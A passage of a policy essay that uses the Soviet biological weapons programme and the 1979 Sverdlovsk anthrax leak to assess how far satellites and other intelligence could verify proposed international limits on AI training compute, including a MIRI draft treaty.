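The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) claimed that American intelligence had monitored the programme for decades. It mentions several installations that could produce germs or toxins on a large scale and load them into weapons, and it maps a suspected test site on an island in the Aral Sea. But it places all the production installations under the Ministry of Defence. The agency either did not know about Biopreparat's factories or kept quiet about them. It more likely did not know, because Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* credits the defections of 1989 and 1992 with revealing the programme's full magnitude.

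A satellite can photograph a double fence, a guarded storage building and a hall large enough for fermentation tanks. A plague vaccine factory might have all three, and the roof hides the tanks. A Biopreparat institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, had at least forty indoor tanks, each two storeys tall.

The Soviet Union also had a large lawful fermentation industry. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the country produced more than a million tons of microbial protein a year for animal feed, more than any other, and its factories also made antibiotics, vitamins and vaccines. An analyst who flagged every fermentation plant would therefore have flagged many lawful ones.

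Even a look inside might not have shown whether the research was military. The agency's director conceded in the booklet's foreword that peaceful and military disease research are "virtually indistinguishable", because public health researchers also need to know how easily a germ infects people and how it behaves in air.

Outdoor weapons tests have fewer innocent explanations, and American agencies did detect testing. But the CIA acknowledged in a declassified report on newer Soviet agents that the data "do not incontrovertibly tie" those agents to the tests. Analysts could tell that the Soviet military was testing something, but they did not know what it was.

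Western intelligence was weak in staffing as well as in sensors. Davis recalls that Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the United States gave up its own biological weapons, and that a senior British official still called the threat "nebulous" in 1979. With more analysts, these governments might have asked sooner why the Soviet Union needed so many institutes, though they would still have had trouble proving the answer.

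### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

After the Second World War the Soviet military turned a former infantry school in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, into a laboratory and production plant inside a base called Compound 19. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from it and killed at least 68 people.

The first public report came that October, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how, as more reports emerged, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepts from the spring. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. This evidence had been in their archives for months, but nobody had had a reason to look for it.

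Their confidence grew slowly, as the documents that Wampler and Blanton published show.

| Date | American assessment |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | A weapons accident is one possible explanation, but there is too little evidence to blame illegal storage |
| January 1980 | New intelligence strengthens the case for an accident; the germ is still uncertain |
| March 1980 | The evidence "points strongly" to an illegal store; weapons production is unconfirmed |
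| October 1981 | A "high probability" that the Soviet Union still has some anthrax for weapons; an active programme at the site is "possible" |
| 1986 | An explosion probably released as much as 10 kilograms of spores |

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This was a good cover story, because anthrax was endemic in the area and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The Carter administration rejected it outright, according to *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (Beecher, 1980). Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, was not convinced by the American account. Analysts thought that some people had first inhaled spores and others had later eaten infected meat, which would explain why the deaths continued for nearly two months. Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease that meat would cause,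 and much of the testimony was second-hand. An American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. By 1988 Meselson considered the Soviet explanation "completely plausible".

Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him investigate in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) found that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military base, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther along the same line.

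American intelligence was therefore right about the source but wrong about some of the details. The anthrax escaped because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent, not because of an explosion. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that workers had already raised concerns about clogged filters. Inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so it could explain the later deaths without infected meat.

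Meselson and American analysts now agreed on where the spores had come from, but they still disagreed about whether the laboratory had broken the convention. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram had escaped, an amount that lawful defensive research could explain. American analysts thought it must have been pounds, and William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure.

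### Two defectors and a president

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad until he defected to Britain in 1989. He described a programme about ten times larger than Western agencies had suspected. In January 1991 a joint British and American team secretly visited Biopreparat sites for the first time. The team knew which institutes to ask for because Pasechnik had identified them.

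Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992. According to Davis, Britain and the United States were afterwards sure enough of continued offensive work to challenge the Russian government openly about it as late as 1993.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told President George Bush in February 1992 that the accident had happened at a weapons site and that the American accusations were correct. He said so publicly that May. He also said that after the outbreak the Soviet leadership had ordered the Sverdlovsk production facilities scrapped, but that the military had moved them instead.

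The Soviet military set up the replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, with an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The United States did not learn the full extent of the operation until 1995, 16 years after the Sverdlovsk accident, when Kazakhstan, by then independent, let an American team visit.

Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. No foreign inspector has been able to check this at the military sites. Western experts had still not visited those sites when Davis wrote in 1999, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that the most important ones were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg and Zilinskas published their history in 2012. Since Vladimir Putin became president, Russian officials have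 again called the whole programme defensive.

### What insiders knew

Pasechnik and Alibek could say what the facilities were for because they had received the orders. A manager knows who pays for a project and whether anyone ever intended to sell the vaccine, none of which changes how the building looks.

How much a witness knows depends on their position, though. Second-hand reports from Sverdlovsk gave death tolls from 40 to 2,000, and some attributed the deaths to a gas explosion or a chemical factory. Even senior Biopreparat staff were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former scientists how the military had planned to use the weapons, the scientists gave educated guesses.

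The programme also shows how long a large workforce can keep a secret. According to Zilinskas, its first defector was Pasechnik, about 15 years after Biopreparat began. Suppose the programme employed an average of 30,000 people over that time, or 450,000 person-years in total. If each person's chance of defecting had been more than about 1 in 150,000 per year, the chance of going 15 years without a defection would have been less than 5%. At that rate, a project with 500 staff would have about a 1% chance of a defection in three years.

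That figure is probably too pessimistic for AI. The Soviet Union tightly restricted foreign travel, whereas many AI specialists have worked abroad. Some proposals would also offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum, which might persuade more specialists to talk. A state could lower the rate again by keeping its specialists at home under guard.

### The American programme that Moscow thought had survived

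The Soviet Union had to judge whether the United States had really given up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in front of journalists. In August 1972 a Soviet team led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons laboratories that the Americans were converting to cancer research. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

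Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had required them to attend briefings on a continuing American programme. The official theory was that the work had moved to universities and private companies. This was false, but visiting former weapons laboratories could not disprove it, because the United States had thousands of other laboratories with suitable equipment. The theory also gave Soviet officials an argument for expanding their own programme. An honest government with a large AI industry could find it just as hard to prove that none of its data centres was training a forbidden model.

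### The scale at which AI becomes as hard to find

AI research can need even less space than biology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10<sup>21</sup> operations. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figure used in the first section, eight H100s draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as a powerful electric shower. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would complete 10<sup>21</sup> operations in under four days. The paper calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

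The electricity a large training run uses and the heat it gives off depend on the amount of computing. A plant growing anthrax, by contrast, need not use more power than one making vaccine, and neither uses enough to stand out among factories. The table applies the first section's assumptions, including a 100-day run in 16-bit arithmetic, to sites of different sizes.

| Total power | H100s | Operations in 100 days | How hard the site is to find |
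|---|---|---|---|
| 11 kW | 8 | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Fits in a room |
| 100 kW | 70 | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning |
| 1 MW | 700 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10 MW | 7,100 | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Near the size at which satellite detection may become reliable |
| 40 MW | 29,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Large cooling plant and substation, unless someone hides them |

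For finding a site, the comparison with the Soviet programme starts to apply somewhere below 10 MW (about 7,000 H100s) and is close at 1 MW. The boundary is rough, and more efficient chips will let larger training runs fit below it.

The same paper reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and that the benefit of several important innovations changes with the scale of training. A secret project could therefore invent many things with a small cluster in a few rooms, but it would eventually need far more chips to find out which were worth keeping.

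A government could run the 29,000 H100s in the last row inside a declared data centre instead of building a new site for them. They amount to about 15% of Epoch AI's estimate for the computing capacity at Omaha, so the government could run lawful services on most of a data centre that size and use the rest for forbidden training. Satellites would detect the building, and its heat would match its declared power. The Soviet case is therefore a fair comparison for learning what a site is used for, however much power the site draws.

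## What proposed AI agreements ask of national technical means

Governments have not agreed to limit how much computing anyone may use for AI, but since 2024 researchers have published several proposals for such limits, including a complete draft treaty. All would use satellites and other intelligence for some of the monitoring, but most rely more on chip records, inspectors and insiders, partly because the proposed limits would cover sites far too small for satellites to find reliably.

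### How much each proposal leaves to outside monitoring

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods for verifying AI agreements by whose consent they need. Five need no one's consent, and the paper calls these national technical means. Three kinds of inspection need the host country's consent, and two methods built into chips need manufacturers to cooperate. Wasil and colleagues expect national technical means to detect large sites but to struggle with violations in software and with deliberate concealment.

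Proposed AI agreements would combine several detection methods in the hope that each will cover gaps in the others. All of the methods may still miss small sites, which have less heat to detect, fewer staff who might talk and fewer chips to import.

Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips and then check that nobody was using the known ones for a forbidden training run. Operators would log what each chip did, and inspectors would repeat some of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trusted. Monitors could also restrict how much data passes between groups of chips, because training usually needs much faster connections than answering users' questions. Nearly all of this would happen inside data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect that outside observers would find it difficult to recognise training from a site's power use if a state were trying to mislead them.

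*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors inside data centres that measure power use and similar quantities
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence, including informants, hacking and intercepted signals

The paper suggests that each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. That seems too optimistic for national intelligence, which took about 15 years to learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The paper itself rates the effectiveness of intelligence as unclear and notes that other countries would find intelligence findings hard to check.

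The paper puts satellite images among 15 supplementary methods, outside its six layers. Most of these methods either cover too little or are clearly evadable. But evading a satellite can create other evidence. For example, few companies have built data centres under water, so a state that hired one would risk a leak from its staff. According to the paper, a state could choose a less specialised hiding place, though this would probably cost more and involve more accomplices than building openly.

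*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, discusses two difficulties with all these methods: more transparency can harm a state's security, and proving that no violation has happened is harder than proving that one has. The report still considers that verification may be workable.

### The draft treaty's intelligence clauses

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, want to postpone the development of AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out their draft treaty article by article. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires inspectors' approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Any cluster with more computing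 capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could enter.

The draft defines national technical means as satellites, aircraft, signals collection, cyber capabilities and other remote sensing. It adopts the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rules against interference and deliberate concealment, with two differences that could cause problems.

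The draft leaves out the old treaty's exemption for current construction practices. This strengthens the ban on concealment, but governments could then accuse each other of concealment for putting chillers indoors or burying power cables, and they would still have to argue about whether it was "deliberate".

Second, the 1972 treaty did not mention hacking. If breaking into a rival's computers counts as national technical means, a country that fixes a security flaw in its own data centre might be interfering with those means. The draft protects only methods consistent with international law, so the parties would probably argue about whether hacking qualifies.

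The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the treaty's technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. That body would not have a full intelligence service of its own. Smaller members would depend heavily on what the two governments chose to share.

A separate clause protects whistleblowers and their families. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. Member states would have to offer them asylum, and punishing them would violate the treaty. The draft does not offer them money, because that might look like paying citizens to betray their country. These protections would mainly help people who could leave the country, since a government already hiding a data centre would have little reason to respect a ban on punishing the engineer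 who revealed it.

If intelligence pointed to a suspicious site, a member could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. Searching vehicles is a sensible precaution, since Iraq drove its enrichment equipment out of the back of a compound while inspectors waited at the front. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. At that rate, checking the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier satellite example would take 50 years, so analysts would have to narrow the list first.

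A larger problem is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The drafters modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A veto would arouse suspicion, but the other country would have only the intelligence it already had.

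### The proposed limits in megawatts

Limits on data centres can also be set in operations per second. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Scher and Thiergart thought an effective tracking system would probably need a lower threshold. The table covers limits down to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, as well as the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips. Its figures assume 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, as in the first section. The training times come from the draft treaty and assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's top speed. The last column gives Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements.

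| H100s | Operations per second | Total power | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Satellite detection if somebody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.02 MW | 2 years | Infeasible |
| 100 | 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.14 MW | 117 days | Infeasible |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Very hard |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> | 14 MW | 28 hours | Uncertain |
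| 100,000 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 140 MW | Under 3 hours | Likely, but not certain |

Satellites might find a hidden site only at the two largest sizes. If a rule counts 8-bit operations, the chip numbers and the power are about half as large, and the power at a limit of 10<sup>19</sup> falls to 7 MW. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on thousands of chips running for months. With 5,000 H100s, or 7 MW, such a site would also be slightly too small for satellites to find.

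The treaty proposal similarly rates satellites as very useful to foreign observers for detecting 10,000 H100s or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use at 100. Satellites alone could not enforce the treaty's absolute limit, because 100 H100s could exceed it in four months with cooling that looked like ordinary air conditioning.

For small clusters, the drafters would rely on sales records, black-market monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. They rate whistleblowers as very useful even for a cluster of 16 chips. This is hard to believe, because 16 chips fit in two servers, which one or two trusted people could look after.

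The timetable is optimistic too. The treaty gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster above 16 chips, but according to an appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years. An honest government could be in breach for more than a year and a half only because it had not finished looking.

Exceeding the limit would not necessarily be dangerous, however. The drafters chose 10<sup>24</sup> operations to leave a safety margin, and DeepSeek had already used about three times that amount to train its V3 model. A secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days would need about 40 MW on the first section's assumptions, and satellites would have a reasonable chance of finding the site. If runs of that size are the real concern, the American standard for arms control, which required timely detection of significant violations only, would let monitors concentrate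 on sites that large. How long they could do so depends on how quickly the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls.

### Less computing for the same model

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Each year's chips also do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's. If both trends continue, the power needed to train an equally capable model falls almost fivefold a year.

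The table applies these rates to the 40 MW site.

| Years from now | H100s needed | Power with H100s | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| 1 | 9,700 | 13 MW | 8 MW |
| 2 | 3,200 | 4.4 MW | 1.7 MW |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1.5 MW | 0.4 MW |

The power needed to train the same model would fall below 10 MW after about 15 months, or 11 months with the newest chips. A large data centre takes about 18 months to build. By the time analysts had used satellites to track a 40 MW site from cleared ground to working chillers, a state could train the same model at a smaller site that they might miss.

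These rates are averages of past progress, and future progress may be faster or slower. A single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A state working in secret might also lack the newest chips or the best methods.

Scher and Thiergart point out that companies with the most chips can use the same progress and may continue to have the best models. The sites that matter could remain large if an agreement is meant to stop anyone from overtaking the leaders, but they will shrink every year if it is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability.

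The draft treaty is meant to do the second, so it also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, partly because efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide. If governments could enforce these restrictions, satellites would stay useful for longer. But the drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without attracting attention. Satellites would therefore remain useful only if people-based monitoring, which also works poorly for small groups, stopped the research.

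### Training spread over many sites

Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, also makes each site smaller. Scher and Thiergart expect large distributed runs to become practical. They consider a hypothetical case in which 20 sites, each with 5,000 H100s, together cost 30% more than a single large site. A government determined to break an agreement could afford the extra cost.

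Monitors would have to find 20 sites of about 7 MW each instead of one 140 MW site, and any of the 20 could be in an existing commercial data centre. If monitors had an independent 50% chance of finding each site, they would almost certainly find at least one. If the chance were 5% per site, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. But they would have found only a medium-sized data centre, and analysts would still have to connect it with the other 19.

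The draft treaty forbids distributed training outside monitored facilities, but a state might try it anyway, using clusters too small to require declaration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original draft did not deal with this threat adequately. Someone who discovered one of these clusters might not be able to show that it was part of a larger operation.

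MIRI responded by adding a limit on memory to the limit on computing speed. A cluster would have to be declared if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that an illegal network would then cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. These estimates are uncertain because they come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to runs larger than anyone has tried.

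MIRI expects other methods to expose such a network too. Governments would account for most chips when the treaty came into force, which would leave few for a secret project. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician would report anything. Inspectors who found one site might also find traces of its connections to the others.

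The argument about technicians is persuasive for tens of thousands of sites, even if most technicians did not know what the machines were for. It is much weaker for 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, which would break the rule on declaring clusters but employ far fewer people. The accounting argument also depends on records that may not exist. MIRI's treaty drafters think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower number would fill all 20 sites. None of MIRI's three methods involves looking for buildings from above.

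### Daley on assurance and secrets

Monitoring small and scattered sites would require more inspections and more detailed records. Daley argues that this access could make an agreement harder to reach, because evidence that a country is complying may also reveal its secrets. To check that a training run stayed within a limit, a monitor might ask for the number of chips, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show which sites do military work and how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis.

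Daley describes a cycle with four steps:

- A state fears espionage, so it restricts what monitors can see.
- The restrictions leave more doubt about whether the state is complying.
- Politicians and officials in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification.
- Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

AI could make the cycle worse. Software that can detect a forbidden training run in a set of records can also reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its computers fail. In five years, better software may extract more from records that seem harmless today. A state might therefore refuse to share data that no current software could exploit.

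Daley's example of the third step comes from nuclear testing. A country could in theory muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban made assumptions that favoured a country trying to cheat this way, while supporters stressed the difficulties and the risk of being caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but these could not settle how much risk was acceptable. Opponents of an AI agreement could use the possibility of an underground data centre in the same way.

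He would reduce the danger by designing monitoring to show only whether the inspected state is complying, and by letting that state check what monitors collected and kept. This could work for records that a state hands over, but, as Daley acknowledges, it can't restrict satellites or intercepts, because no state can control what foreign analysts infer from them. An analyst could combine a deliberately uninformative declaration with thermal images and job adverts and learn more than the state meant to disclose.

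The cycle is plausible but not inevitable. When American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, the additional access reduced uncertainty about yields and helped the two governments agree on a protocol. But those measurements revealed fairly little besides the size of an explosion. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable software, so a state has more to lose by letting monitors in.

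### Warning in place of a cap

Daley suggests a more modest bargain in which neither side has to stop developing AI. The United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size before starting them, and the declared runs would be monitored. Each government would then have time to respond to the other's progress. He thinks this could appeal to both if neither expected a short lead in AI to become permanent. A government that expected a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn the other.

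If two states agreed only to warn each other of training runs, national technical means would have almost the same job as under a cap, because an undeclared run is no easier to detect than a forbidden one. Missing a run would do less harm, however. A state that obeyed a cap while its rival cheated could fall behind, but under a warning agreement it would have continued its own work and lost some time to prepare.

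Satellites suit this purpose quite well when a country builds a new site, since construction gives many months of notice. They are of little use when a training run starts in an existing data centre. As Daley notes, detection after a model has been trained and copied comes too late to be a warning. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 28 hours, which is probably less time than analysts would need to obtain and interpret a clear thermal image.

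### Deterrence without an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without a treaty. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back.

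The threat works only if rivals can see a dangerous project before it succeeds. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the proposal assumes, because improvements in algorithms may not be visible even though large data centres are.

Al Kibar supports his objection. American analysts confirmed the building's purpose only with photographs from inside, and a data centre's exterior reveals even less about its use. A government might act too late if it waited for certainty, but if it acted on suspicion it might attack a lawful business, much as a false alarm contributed to the war in Iraq.

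Deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI project depends more on timely intelligence than nuclear deterrence does. Neither superpower needed to know what the other was doing each month, because both had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. Sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes the project, so a state has to detect the project in time.

The threat could also make observation harder, because a state that expected attacks on its data centres would have good reason to bury them or divide them among many sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's idea is therefore most credible for large projects that remain in a few visible places.

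In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues include a similar threat, a clause on "protective actions" that refers to self-defence and allows pre-emptive measures against a forbidden project. They also note that concentrating chips in declared facilities would make them easier to disable. Members would at least have declarations and inspections to draw on before deciding to act, though the veto on inspections could leave them with only intelligence in the cases that mattered most.

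### Official talks

In February 2025 the American vice president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, quotes the speech and is also sceptical of arms control for AI. It says that treating AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap is a "category error", because countries really compete over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a serious argument against caps, but it doesn't show that monitoring is impossible, because observers can count computing power and chip factories at least roughly.

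On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

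These announcements concerned communication and set no limits on chips, data centres or training runs, so they contain no commitments for either government to verify. They do not show whether officials discussed verification. An incident channel could still help monitors. If American analysts saw something alarming at a Chinese site, officials could use the channel to ask about it privately, as the United States and the Soviet Union could in the Standing Consultative Commission under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

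Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist and suggest working towards the treaty in stages. In an early stage, countries would voluntarily disclose how many data centres and AI models they had above an agreed size. Satellites could help check the list of data centres, especially if it covered only sites above about 10 MW and gave their locations, so that analysts knew where to look. A large campus missing from the list would give the two governments something specific to discuss.
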